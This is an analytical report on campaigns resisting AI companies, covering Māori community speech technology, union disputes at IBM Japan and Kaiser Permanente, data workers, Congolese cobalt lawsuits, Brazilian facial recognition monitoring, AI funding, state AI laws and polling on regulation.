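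Te Hiku used Nvidia's software and chips for a later version, which Nvidia reported in 2024 was 92 per cent accurate at transcribing te reo and 82 per cent accurate for speech that mixes te reo and English. If Nvidia counted by the word, that means about 8 mistakes in every 100 words of te reo and 18 in mixed speech. Such a transcript is good enough for finding a passage in an archive, but someone would have to correct it before publication.

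Te Hiku shares the recordings only under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. The licence treats the broadcaster as the data's guardian, not its owner. Organisations that want access must respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers agreed to, and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. A conventional open licence would let a company build a product from the recordings and sell it back to the people who made them.

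A licence binds only those who accept it, and it can't stop a company from copying te reo broadcasts that are already online. Te Hiku protects its recordings mainly by keeping them on its own systems, so a company has to ask for access. An artist who uses Nightshade is in a much weaker position, because they have to publish their pictures to make a living and then hope that the alteration survives.

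### Permacomputing and the other Possible Futures

Permacomputing is an approach to designing and using computers. The link collection *awesome permacomputing* describes it as both a concept and a community of practice. The name comes from permaculture, a way of farming that tries to work with natural cycles and keep the soil fertile. Applied to computers, this means keeping old machines running, writing programs small enough to run on them, and using no more energy than a task needs. The collection links to a wiki about maintaining and repurposing devices, and to Low-tech Magazine, which runs a version of its website on a solar-powered server that goes offline during long stretches of bad weather.

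Few businesses would accept that, but the example raises a reasonable question about which services need to be available at all times. Supporters of permacomputing doubt the assumption behind the data center boom that computing should keep growing. They offer no replacement for ChatGPT, but their habits would save energy and materials whether or not anyone used AI.

Hao's announcement, as spitevillage reproduced it, mentions eight Possible Futures without naming any, and Ruth and Meyers name only these two. The two projects are at very different stages, since one is a working tool and the other is mostly a set of principles.

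### Can small systems do enough?

A small system like Te Hiku's turns speech into text, but it can't summarise the recording, translate it into Spanish or write a program to organise the archive. The large general models can do all of these, and they keep getting better. Someone who needs help with difficult code or a long legal document will not get it from a speech recogniser or an old laptop.

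Supporters of small systems reply that many needs are narrow, such as transcribing broadcasts or forecasting rain for farmers. The user knows in advance what goes in and what should come out, so a model that does one thing well is enough. Such a model is also easier to test, because there is a right answer to check its output against. Te Hiku's tool is good evidence for this, since a few hundred hours of speech were enough to make it useful.

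But people usually want help with more than one kind of task. An office worker may need to translate an email, fix a spreadsheet and draft a letter in one day. Three small tools might do those jobs well, but somebody has to find them, pay for them and keep them working, and a single chatbot spares the worker that effort. Much of the appeal of general models lies in this convenience, which remains even if a small model can match them on one task.

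Large companies can also enter narrow markets. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, has covered te reo since its release in 2022, so the case for Te Hiku rests on who decides how the recordings are used and who benefits, not only on the claim that nobody else would serve the language. Those reasons would still matter if a large company's tool became more accurate, though some speakers would probably switch.

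Small systems also need money. The New Zealand government gave the broadcaster Te Hiku NZ$13 million over seven years for its language technology. Te Hiku still relies on Nvidia's chips. A community can control its data and model and still buy its hardware from one of the companies the list opposes.

The reply is most convincing for public bodies and other organisations with a clear, repeated task. A hospital that needs dictation or a library that needs a searchable archive can specify its requirements, test a small system against a large one and choose the small one if it meets them. An individual who asks about many different things has much less reason to choose a small system.

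## Workers who train AI or are managed by it

Workers acting together can put more pressure on a company than one chatbot subscriber who cancels, because an employer can seldom replace a whole workforce at short notice. They have four main ways to do this. They can strike, which interrupts the employer's business. They can use bargaining rights, which oblige the employer to negotiate and, in some countries, to explain its decisions. They can file a legal complaint, asking a court or regulator to enforce a duty the employer already has. They can also seek publicity, which can damage the employer's standing with customers, politicians and future recruits.

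Most campaigns combine these, but the labor cases in the AI Resist List rely on them to different degrees. The table also includes a second Kaiser dispute, which is more directly about AI than the one in the catalogue.

| Workers | Main leverage | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM employees in Japan | Bargaining rights and a legal complaint | Information about AI in pay reviews |
| Kaiser therapists in Southern California | Long strike, publicity, political pressure | Better pay, pensions and working time |
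| Kaiser therapists in Northern California | One-day strike, complaint to regulators, publicity | A supportive resolution from San Francisco |
| Data workers in Kenya and the Philippines | Publicity, lobbying, mutual support | New organisations and a small care programme |
| Amazon employees | Publicity | No known concession |

### IBM Japan and the duty to bargain

In August 2019 IBM Japan announced that it had started using its AI system Watson to make suggestions to managers in pay reviews. The union JMITU, which has a branch at the company, asked which factors Watson used and what managers were shown. It also asked for information about Watson's training data, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2022). IBM refused to disclose the information, saying that Watson was only a support tool.

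Japanese law gave the union a way to challenge the refusal. The constitution guarantees workers the right to bargain collectively, and an employer that refuses to negotiate without just cause may be committing an unfair labor practice, as Monolith Law Office explains. In April 2020 JMITU took IBM to the Tokyo labor commission, accusing the company of bargaining in bad faith and interfering with the union, both of which Article 7 of the Labor Union Act forbids.

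This complaint was a clever choice because JMITU only had to argue that a union can't bargain properly over pay when the employer won't explain how it arrives at the figures. Proving that Watson was unfair would have been very hard without the information IBM was withholding.

IBM Japan (2022) said in its defense that AI collected data for the people doing the evaluations, that videos on its intranet explained this to staff, and that the AI's information did not lead directly to salary adjustments. The union's lawyer warned of discrimination, invasion of privacy and evaluations that nobody could explain. He also feared automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. This could happen even if IBM's description is accurate, since a manager can have the final say and still approve almost everything the software suggests.

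The two sides settled on 1 August 2024, more than four years after the petition. The union published the terms in JMITU's *AI不当労働行為事件勝利和解* (2024). IBM Japan agreed to disclose the heading of every item Watson considers and explain how the items relate to the criteria in the company's pay rules. If a union member gets no raise, a pay cut or a low rating, and the union raises specific doubts, the company must disclose as much of Watson's suggestion as needed to resolve them. IBM also promised to discuss any future doubts about the method in good faith.

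Watson uses 40 items, according to HCAMag's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation*, which cites the newspaper Asahi Shimbun. IBM agreed to the terms in a settlement, so the headline's "ordered" is misleading. Other unions can copy the terms, but they can't cite a ruling that IBM broke the law by keeping the information secret.

A list of headings also doesn't show how much each item counts. If the list included an employee's skills and current salary, the union would know that Watson uses both, but not whether one counts ten times as much as the other. The right to see suggestions in disputed cases may prove more useful, because the union can compare several members with low ratings and look for a pattern. JMITU said the next challenge was to make sure the evaluations were valid and fair, including the criteria and the algorithm behind them.

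The agreement covers only pay. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, describes another IBM tool, HiRo, which gathers data on employees and suggests candidates for promotion. IBM introduced it in its global business in 2023, while the Tokyo dispute was continuing. An employer can adopt new software much faster than a union can get information about existing software, so a right to be told about new tools before they are introduced would be more useful than another case like this one.

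### The two Kaiser disputes

In October 2024, nearly 2,400 mental health workers at the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente went on strike in Southern California. The strike lasted 196 days, according to *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* (2025) by the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW). NUHW lists three core issues, none of which is AI: pay, pensions, and time for work outside therapy sessions, such as writing notes and answering patients.

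On 8 April 2025, eight of the strikers began a five-day hunger strike. The Pride LA's *Mental Health Workers Conclude Hunger Strike Amid Six-Month Labor Dispute* (2025) lists their demands as fairer pay, restored pensions and guaranteed time between sessions. Molnar adds that they spent 24 hours of the fast protesting against the future role of AI in mental health care. She connects the protest to their wider complaint that Kaiser was turning care into an assembly line, with more patients in less time and software replacing clinical judgment.

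The strikers won a four-year contract with raises totalling 20 per cent, a new pension plan and five guaranteed hours a week for work outside sessions, up from two. Members had backed the contract by 1,799 to 24 while voting was still open. The union's summary of the contract lists no provision on AI. The strikers also got no guarantee of better staffing, according to Truthout's *Kaiser Mental Health Workers Win Big After Long Strike*. The case is good evidence that a long strike can improve pay and working time, but no evidence that one can limit an employer's use of AI.

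It is also hard to tell which form of pressure worked. Kaiser did not bargain between late October and mid-January, so the strike alone did not get it to negotiate quickly. One likely reason is that Kaiser is also an insurer, and its members keep paying for their insurance when therapists are on strike. Healthcare Dive reports that state legislators wrote to Kaiser's chief executive in December. Talks sped up only in the last two weeks, after the hunger strike and with the help of two mediators. The hunger strike may have made a difference, but Kaiser was also under other kinds of pressure by then.

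AI was much more central to a separate dispute in Northern California, where NUHW's therapists had been without a contract since September 2025. The union accused Kaiser of proposals that would "open the door to replacing therapist jobs with artificial intelligence" in *Kaiser mental health strike to start at 6am Wednesday March 18* (2026). AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* reports that about 2,400 therapists and other mental health staff stopped work for a day, and more than 23,000 nurses joined them. Kaiser called the union's claim false and said that AI would not replace human assessment or make decisions about care.

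In July the union then complained to state regulators that Kaiser was breaking state law by screening patients and recommending care through "a digital, automated algorithm" without clinician oversight, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026). Such an algorithm could be anything from a chatbot to a scored questionnaire. The complaint can succeed either way, because it concerns who makes the decision, not how advanced the software is.

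Kaiser clinicians also took their objections to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. At a hearing that month, they discussed contract language that would let Kaiser expand its use of AI while laying off more staff (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Supervisors Hold Hearing on Kaiser’s Push to Expand AI Use*). The board later adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). The resolution may embarrass Kaiser but can't compel it to act. The regulators could do more, although NUHW's remark that Kaiser "has been punished and fined so many times" suggests that penalties don't always change its behaviour.

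### What other unions got from Kaiser

A different group of Kaiser unions, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, did negotiate an agreement on AI in 2025. The Alliance represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) is a detailed case study of the agreement, which sets up a national task force with five members from the unions and five from management. The task force shares information about planned technology, discusses concerns and makes recommendations. Kaiser also has more than 3,500 teams in which staff and managers from the same department meet to improve their work, and the agreement encourages these teams to propose uses for AI.

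The hardest question was when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from the moment managers identify a problem that AI might solve, because managers have made most of the important choices by the time a product is ready. Management objected that early talks could expose confidential information and would be impractical because Kaiser makes technology decisions in so many places. The negotiators left much of the dispute unresolved and gave the task force the job of developing processes for early involvement.

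It also gives workers less power than the language of partnership suggests. The body can make recommendations but can't veto a product, and with equal numbers on each side, management can block any recommendation it dislikes. The unions did get a commitment to timely notice of new monitoring technology, which is useful because a union that learns about a tool before its launch can still organise against it.

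Kochan and colleagues watched the AI talks closely and praise the agreement. But Kochan had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers in AI decisions before negotiations began, so the researchers are partly assessing the results of their own advice. Their report is a better guide to how the two sides reached the agreement than to whether it will work, which depends on how the task force uses its powers.

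Kaiser and the Alliance have worked in partnership since 1997, a history that few other employers and unions share. The United Food and Commercial Workers provides a more ordinary example. Its Southern California branches announced a four-year contract in 2026 for over 4,000 Kaiser pharmacy workers, lab technicians and others after a dispute that included a three-day strike. MyNewsLA reports that the contract includes language to guard against the impact of AI. How much this protects workers depends on the wording, since a promise to consult them would be far weaker than a ban on AI-related layoffs.

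These agreements suggest that the length of a strike has little to do with whether a contract mentions AI. To get AI into a contract, a union has to make it a bargaining demand and be willing to give up something else for it. NUHW's members in Southern California were fighting for pensions and working time, and made their biggest gains on those issues.

### California's AI therapy bill

NUHW also joined three professional associations in sponsoring SB 903, a California bill on AI in mental health care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill would have reserved therapy for licensed professionals and restricted how they could use AI in their work. It would also have stopped companies from offering or advertising therapy from companion chatbots. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, said in a statement from his office that AI could be a professional's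 tool but "cannot be the professional itself".

Unlike a contract, a law like this applies to employers without unions, and a company can't trade it away in the next round of bargaining. It also gives therapists and patients a common cause. In another statement from the Office of Senator Padilla, a Kaiser therapist said she and her colleagues had already seen AI recommend the wrong type of treatment. Legislators may find an argument about patient safety more persuasive than one about jobs.

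The bill passed its final votes by 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that he signed a separate bill, AB 1979. Both votes on SB 903 were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but LegiScan lists no override attempt. The two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, so supporters need a new bill.

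### Data workers and the companies behind their employers

JMITU could make IBM negotiate because IBM employed its members. Many data workers instead work for a contractor, often in another country, hired by the AI company that uses their work.

Suppose an AI company pays a contractor $5 for each hour of labelling. The contractor pays the worker $2, spends $2.50 on offices, managers and equipment, and keeps 50 cents. If the workers demand another dollar an hour, the contractor can't afford it, because it would lose 50 cents on every hour of work. The AI company could cover the raise by paying $6, but the workers have no contract with it and usually can't oblige it to negotiate. If they strike, it can move the work to another contractor without dismissing anyone itself.

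Outsourcing therefore separates the company that has the money from the employer that has the legal duties. It also makes publicity less effective, because workers who don't know which company will use their labels can't tell the public whom to blame. CWA, an American communications workers' union, says data workers in the United States also face serious structural barriers to being heard, and calls on both AI companies and their contractors to respect workers' right to organise.

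Data labelers in Nairobi founded the Data Labelers Association, which had nearly 900 members by May 2026, according to Molnar. It campaigns for fair conditions, understandable contracts, and recognition of the mental and emotional effort of training AI. Members can also get mental health support. An association can unite workers from different contractors more easily than a union at a single company can. Molnar doesn't report that any contractor has agreed to bargain with the association.

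Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former content moderator, designed a programme of psychotherapy, expressive arts, peer support and community healing for data workers. She drew on her own experience as a moderator and on extensive interviews with others. A pilot in Kenya will support 20 to 50 people.

A pilot of that size can show whether workers attend, find the sessions helpful and stay to the end. It can't reliably show how much the programme improves their health without a comparison group of similar workers who haven't yet received the care. The programme also puts no pressure on AI companies. If grants fund the care or volunteers provide it, they cover a cost of the industry that the companies would otherwise have to meet or ignore. That is no reason to withhold help from people who need it now, but a campaign would also have to ask who should pay once the pilot ends.

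In the Philippines, several organisations that represent digital workers formed the Coalition of Digital Employees – Artificial Intelligence, or CODE AI. Many of these workers do customer service and other office jobs that foreign companies outsource. CODE AI documents the harm AI causes when outsourcing firms adopt it, tries to hold those firms accountable, and wants workers to take part in making AI policy.

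Lobbying a government makes sense for workers who can't reach the client. A national law can bind every contractor in the country, so local rivals can't undercut a contractor by treating their staff worse. If the law makes the work more expensive, clients can still move it abroad, and they may be able to replace some of it with AI. CODE AI therefore has to seek rules strong enough to help its members without speeding up the loss of their jobs.

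### The Amazon letter

Amazon's office workers have advantages over outsourced data workers because they work directly for the company and many have skills that are expensive to replace. In 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter warning the company's leaders that its rapid push into AI was undermining its climate commitments and helping to build a more militarised surveillance state. According to Molnar, they demanded that Amazon stop running AI on dirty energy, give employees a say in its AI plans, and keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and deportations.

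Molnar's account of the letter mentions no reply from Amazon and no change in its plans. Fewer than one in a thousand of the company's roughly 1.5 million employees signed it. The signatories' roles matter more than their number, because 50 engineers who refused to work on a particular system could delay it, while a thousand people scattered across the company might not. A letter doesn't commit anyone to refuse work, but it shows each signatory how many colleagues agree, which people need to know before they risk their jobs together.

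The demands also differ in how much they would disrupt Amazon's business. Amazon could give employees a formal role through a body like Kaiser's task force without cancelling any projects. Using only clean energy could slow data center construction, and refusing surveillance work would mean turning down customers. If the organisers want an early win, a formal role for employees is the most realistic demand, and it would give them a way to press for the other two.

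Some of Amazon's activists have since taken up issues beyond the company. In March 2026 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group of Amazon workers, published *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, a statement by tech workers about an American surveillance law that Congress was preparing to renew. The workers objected that government agencies could buy information about people without a warrant and use AI to search it. A law that closed this loophole would also bind Amazon's competitors, so Amazon couldn't argue that it would lose the business to them.

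### Are layoffs a bet on future AI?

In her Democracy Now! interview, Hao also discussed layoffs in the technology industry. Meta had just sent notices to about 8,000 workers, around a tenth of its staff, as it turned towards AI. Hao said that such companies were cutting costs partly because they were spending so much on developing AI, and that they were "making a future bet" that AI would later do the work of the people they dismissed. She said the layoffs were "not, in fact, a representation of what AI can currently do". Companies in other industries, she added, were making the same bet and using AI to justify cuts.

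Hao's statement contains two claims, one about why companies dismiss workers and one about what AI can do. Each needs its own evidence, because a company might dismiss workers to save money even if AI can already do part of their work.

Some evidence supports her account of the motive. According to the same programme, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that the company was training AI on its own workforce. A company still collecting examples of how its employees work probably doesn't yet have software that can replace all of them. If Kaiser's clinicians correctly read the contract language they objected to, it would also fit her description, because it would secure the right to replace people before the company says it has any plan to.

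But Meta's layoffs could pay for only a small part of its AI spending, which runs to tens of billions of dollars a year. If each of the 8,000 workers cost the company $300,000 a year, dismissing them would save $2.4 billion. The layoffs may still reassure investors that Meta is controlling its costs. Hao's explanation also fits companies outside the AI industry less well, since most of them aren't building AI models and don't have comparable expenses.

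The best evidence against her claim about ability is work that software has already taken over. Keidanren reports that HiRo shortened IBM's quarterly promotion process from ten weeks to six and cut the support needed from human resources staff by an estimated 85 per cent. If 20 people had each spent a quarter of their time on that support, the cut would equal about four full-time jobs. IBM could then employ fewer people even though the software can't do any one person's whole job.

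IBM sells this kind of technology to other companies, so it has a reason to present its results favourably. A saving in one department doesn't show how many layoffs across the economy are due to AI, but it is enough to show that Hao's statement is too broad. Her statement is weakest for programming, where AI tools improved greatly between early 2025 and late 2026.

*AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026) is an interview with Alex Hanna, the research director at DAIR. In her introduction, Hayes accepts that automation has already displaced some workers, but she thinks employers far more often use AI to watch, control and devalue the people they keep. That description fits the IBM dispute, in which Watson helped to set people's pay without replacing them.

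A company's announcement can't establish why it laid people off, because "AI has made us more efficient" sounds better to investors than "we spent too much". What the company does in the following months is better evidence. If it quietly rehires, sends the work to contractors or leaves the remaining staff to work longer hours, AI was probably not doing the job. If it produces as much as before without any of these, AI may well have replaced some of the work, although the company could also have had more staff than it needed. Comparing teams whose work AI can do with teams whose work it can't would help to distinguish these explanations.

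Unions need to know whether the software already works or the employer is betting that it will. An employer that is still betting depends on its workers, who can strike or demand a say in how it builds their replacement. Once the software works, they have much less leverage. The best time to bargain over AI is therefore before anyone can prove that it will take the jobs.

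## Minerals, surveillance, funding and public policy

Children who dig cobalt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have even less leverage over technology companies than data workers in Nairobi do, because several mining, trading and refining businesses stand between them and those companies. Campaigns under the list's resource extraction pillar therefore rely heavily on outsiders, such as lawyers and consumers, to press the companies on the miners' behalf.

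### How much Congolese cobalt goes into AI?

The Congo produces about 71 per cent of the world's cobalt and 35 per cent of its coltan, according to Tricontinental's *The Congolese Fight for Their Own Wealth* (2024). Coltan is an ore of tantalum, a metal that manufacturers use in capacitors, small components that keep the voltage steady on the circuit boards of phones, cars and AI servers. Most cobalt goes into rechargeable batteries. Chipmakers also use tiny amounts of both metals in extremely thin layers around the wiring inside a chip.

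Molnar writes that "AI and other industries" are driving demand for cobalt, gold, copper and coltan, but does not estimate AI's share. For cobalt it must be small, because AI servers run on mains electricity and many of the backup batteries in data centers contain no cobalt. An electric car battery of a type that uses cobalt contains several kilograms, roughly a thousand times the few grams in a phone battery. AI is more closely connected to copper, which data centers need in large amounts for wiring, and to tantalum.

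Cobalt is therefore a weak example of extraction from the Congo for AI in particular. It better illustrates how large technology companies, including some that now also lead the AI industry, treat the people at the start of their supply chains.

### Friends of the Congo

The advocacy group Friends of the Congo works with a local partner in the former Katanga province to get children out of the mines and into education. The group cites an estimate that at least 40,000 children work in Congolese mines. Since 2008, it has also organised Congo Week, an annual week of teaching and protest. The theme of the 2026 event, held from 18 to 24 October, was sovereignty, meaning Congolese control over land, resources and data.

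Schooling helps the children who get it, but it doesn't change what companies pay for cobalt or whom they buy it from. The group tried to change that more directly by supporting a lawsuit brought by injured children and bereaved families.

### The lawsuit over deaths in cobalt mines

International Rights Advocates, an American legal organisation, filed the suit in December 2019 against Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. It first represented 14 plaintiffs and later 16. One of them, called John Doe 1 in the court papers, was 15 when he started carrying sacks of rock for ten to fifteen cents a trip. He fell nearly twenty feet into a tunnel and was paralysed.

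The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Doe 1 v. Apple Inc.* (2024) sets out the supply chain as the plaintiffs described it. In one branch, the Kamoto Copper Company supplies cobalt to its owner, the mining and trading company Glencore, which sells it to Umicore. Umicore refines the cobalt and sells it to Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft. The plaintiffs alleged that Kamoto let members of the Congolese Presidential Guard bring children onto one of its sites to dig. They also alleged that the guards sold the ore to buying houses, and that suppliers mixed cobalt from forced labor with cobalt from other sources. The case ended before trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

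The plaintiffs relied on the Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act, which allows victims to sue anyone who "knowingly benefits" from "participation in a venture" that uses forced labor. They argued that the whole supply chain was a venture, that the five companies knew about the forced labor in it, and that hunger, debt and threats of blacklisting had forced the children to work. They did not claim that the companies ran the mines.

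A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2021, and three appeals judges unanimously upheld the dismissal in March 2024. But the appeals judges rejected the lower court's view that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case at all. Standing requires an injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. The plaintiffs had linked every injury to a mine run by a subsidiary of one of the companies' suppliers. By contrast, the D.C. Circuit's *Coubaly v. Cargill, Inc* (2025) recounts that a trial judge in a similar suit over cocoa found no standing because the former child workers did not connect the chocolate companies to any specific plantation.

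The plaintiffs had standing only to seek money. They had also asked for an order to stop the use of forced child labor, but they described themselves as former miners, so an order about future mining would not have helped them. The judges also doubted that such an order would work, because the suppliers might have sold their cobalt to buyers other than the five companies.

The claim for money failed because the judges took participation in a "venture" to mean sharing in a risky enterprise. The companies only bought cobalt from their suppliers and neither owned part of them nor shared their profits and losses. The judges contrasted this with a case about motel operators who kept working with a trafficker after his abuse of a young woman had become apparent. The plaintiffs pointed out that Apple had commissioned an audit of one supplier and that the companies had pushed suppliers to join a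 scheme for better mining, but the judges did not think that encouraging a supplier to behave well amounted to controlling it.

The judges wrote that the only control they could see was the companies' "right to stop purchasing cobalt". In Sharp's theory of pillars, that right is a source of power that a big enough customer could use to change how a mine operates. But as these judges read the law, companies have no duty to use it. The law may even favor companies that stay uninvolved, since one that bought a stake in a mine to improve it would come closer to joining a venture than one that bought cobalt without asking questions.

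The ruling leaves some room for another attempt. The plaintiffs had alleged that the companies "and other members of the venture" controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the Congolese supply chain, without giving each company's share. The judges said this combined figure would not be enough even if market power could count. A complaint with precise figures might do better, though the judges did not say it would. They also did not decide whether the children's work was legally forced labor or whether the act covers abuses abroad.

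At least one supporter in the Congo said he had to flee the country because of the case. Auguste Mutombo, who runs an organisation that tries to improve conditions in small-scale mining, left with his family after people linked him to the lawsuit, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Human rights activist 'forced to flee DRC' over child cobalt mining lawsuit*.

### Suing over advertising instead

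During the first case, Microsoft said publicly that it did not tolerate child labor in its supply chain and held suppliers to high standards. In court, its lawyer, speaking for all five companies, said they were merely "buying cobalt". The two positions are compatible, but the account Microsoft gave customers was much more reassuring than the one its lawyer gave the judge.

The plaintiffs' lawyers have since built new cases on this contrast. In August 2025 they sued Tesla, accusing it of deceiving consumers about its supply chain (Collingsworth, 2025, *Tesla sued over alleged forced labour and greenwashing in cobalt supply chain*). In November they sued Apple under a Washington, D.C., consumer protection law. International Rights Advocates accuses Apple of misleading customers about cobalt and coltan, some of it probably from the Rubaya mines, which have helped fund armed groups. Apple has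 denied wrongdoing over Congolese minerals. *US group sues Apple over Congo conflict minerals* reported that French prosecutors had dropped a related case for lack of evidence, while a criminal complaint in Belgium remained open.

These suits avoid the problem of proving a venture, because the lawyers need to show only that the advertising was misleading. But a victory would achieve less. The Apple suit seeks an order against deceptive marketing, which Apple could obey by making more modest claims while buying the same minerals. Families of dead miners would receive nothing. Campaigners would gain mainly if Apple found it cheaper to improve its supply chain than to tone down its claims.

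### O Panóptico and police facial recognition in Brazil

O Panóptico, the Brazilian project that monitors police use of facial recognition, belongs to CESeC, a research centre in Rio de Janeiro that studies policing. The police software turns each face on camera into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets for people on a wanted list. If two sets are similar enough, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

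Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms, because hardly anyone who walks past a camera is wanted. Suppose a million people pass, 100 of them are wanted, and the software recognises 90 of those. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alerts, so only 90 of 1,090 alerts, or about 8 per cent, are correct. A police force that publicises the 90 arrests but not the false alerts will make the system look far better than it is, which is why independent records are valuable.

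In 2025 CESeC counted 376 active facial recognition projects that could monitor almost 83 million people, about 40 per cent of the population. The 83 million are the people who live in places with a project, though a resident of a large city may rarely pass one of its cameras. In the total of 376, a small trial and a statewide system each count as one project.

O Panóptico has no power to restrict the technology, but its public count can still give others evidence to press for restrictions. A councillor who wants to question a contract can see what other cities have bought, and a defence lawyer can learn that a client's arrest may have begun with a software match. Ruth and Meyers report no city that gave up a system because of the project, and the 2025 count shows that the technology had spread widely despite the monitoring.

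### Pressure on investors and subsidies

The AI Resist List has a funding pillar, but the main published accounts of the launch do not name the actions under that pillar. In general, campaigners try to make funding for AI companies scarcer, more expensive or subject to conditions.

A developer that borrows $10 billion at 6 per cent interest pays $600 million a year in interest. If enough lenders refuse and the others demand 7 per cent, the developer pays another $100 million a year. That is a significant cost, but a company that expects very large profits would probably still borrow.

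Pension funds are an obvious target because their members can demand to know where their savings go. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, which looks at military uses, found that at least 182 funds have invested in companies developing high-risk AI. The analysis covered 32 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It shows that many teachers and nurses have some connection to these companies, but not how much of the companies' capital comes from pension funds. If the funds supplied only 2 per cent of a company's capital, the company could easily replace that money.

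Public subsidies give campaigners a different kind of leverage, because officials have to justify them to voters. Whether ending a subsidy would stop a project depends on how profitable the project is without it. A project that costs €100 million and is expected to bring in €95 million would lose €5 million without a subsidy but make €5 million with a €10 million grant, so withdrawing the grant would probably end it. If the same project were expected to bring in €120 million, withdrawing the grant would only cut the profit from €30 million to €20 million, so the company would still build it and the public would save €10 million.

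Campaigners also need to know how much money governments have spent. Open Future (2026) warns that widely quoted figures for European AI funding often mix spending with future commitments and broader political pledges. Campaigners who oppose an announced €1 billion may be opposing money that no parliament has approved. This can be an advantage, because it is easier to attach conditions to a subsidy before officials sign the contract.

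### Molnar's four demands and the new state laws

The four demands Molnar draws from the list go well beyond any of these campaigns. She wants companies to reveal what they are building, with what resources and at whose expense. She wants workers and communities to be the "ultimate decision-makers" on AI, rather than people whom officials merely consult. She wants AI law to protect miners, content moderators and data workers. Finally, she asks whether the land, water and energy behind AI will be a public resource or a private asset, and wants democratic conditions on who may build.

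California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers of the most capable AI models to publish plans for managing severe risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a model. A tunnel collapse in a cobalt mine would not meet that definition, regardless of the death toll, because it does not involve a model.

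| Molnar's demand | What the two state laws offer |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Safety plans and incident reports, but no accounts of water, energy or labor |
| Participation | Protection for some whistleblowers in California, but no say for workers or communities |
| Supply chain | Nothing for miners or data workers |
| Control of infrastructure | A plan for a public computing cluster in California, but no new power over private sites |

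Molnar is therefore right that these laws leave most of her agenda untouched, but she goes too far in writing that a framework without miners, moderators and data workers "is not governing AI". A rule that makes developers report dangerous failures governs something important, even if it does nothing for a moderator in Kenya. Labor, mining and planning laws may also suit some of her demands better than an AI law, since an injured miner needs protection whether the cobalt ends up in a server or a car.

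She also thinks disclosure would "fundamentally disrupt" the industry if governments enforced it consistently. Experience with minerals suggests otherwise. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered companies listed in the United States to report on certain minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Congo. The rule covered tantalum but not cobalt. Fifteen years later, lawyers were still suing Apple over tantalum. Disclosure works better when someone can act on it, as when the union JMITU obtained information from IBM that it could use in pay negotiations.

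Participation is the hardest demand to put into practice, because the people affected may disagree. A county might want a data center's tax revenue while a town downstream worries about its water. Giving both a veto could block almost any project, but letting only the county decide would leave the town with no more say than before. A law would have to choose between these arrangements, and Molnar doesn't explain how.

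### Do 80 per cent of Americans want AI regulation?

Hao told Democracy Now! that 80 per cent of Americans "in the latest polling" were concerned about AI, and added that "they support AI regulation." She didn't name the poll. Concern about AI and support for regulating it are separate opinions, and the figure for each depends heavily on the question asked.

Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That is strong support, because the question mentioned the trade-off. In June, 50 per cent told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and another 38 per cent felt both equally. People in the second group could truthfully tell another pollster that they were "somewhat concerned", so a question without that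 comparison could plausibly find 80 per cent of people concerned.

Hao's broader point, that most Americans want AI regulated, is well supported. But Gallup asked about rules for safety and data security, and someone who wants those rules may have no opinion on cobalt mines or public ownership of computing. The poll is therefore much better evidence of support for laws like SB 53 than for Molnar's four demands.

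### The executive orders of 2026

On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI. Hao cited the polling to explain why this was a setback. She said there had "potentially" been some momentum towards federal regulation until technology billionaires stopped it.

The executives did not stop the order for long. In June Trump issued one calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Without the text that Trump was due to sign in May, it is impossible to tell how much the executives' objections changed the order. The June order fits Hao's account of their influence better if the May version was stricter.

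Thirty days could be enough for officials to discover that a model helps people break into computer systems, but the public would learn nothing new, and the order does not address the supply chain. An order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, came closer to the concerns of the list's labor campaigns. It told state agencies to explore ways to protect workers and prepare them for job losses caused by AI, which falls far short of granting protections.

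## How local campaigns block or delay a data center

Counties, towns, utilities and state agencies mostly decide whether a particular data center gets built. A developer needs approval from several of them, and a single refusal can hold up a project worth billions of dollars. Opponents can lobby or sue each of these bodies.

### From a land option to construction

A developer usually begins by buying an option on a site, which gives it the right to buy the land at an agreed price within a fixed period. An option costs much less than the land, so the developer loses relatively little money if it fails to get approvals. Local officials often sign confidentiality agreements at this stage, and residents may learn about the project only when it appears on a meeting agenda.

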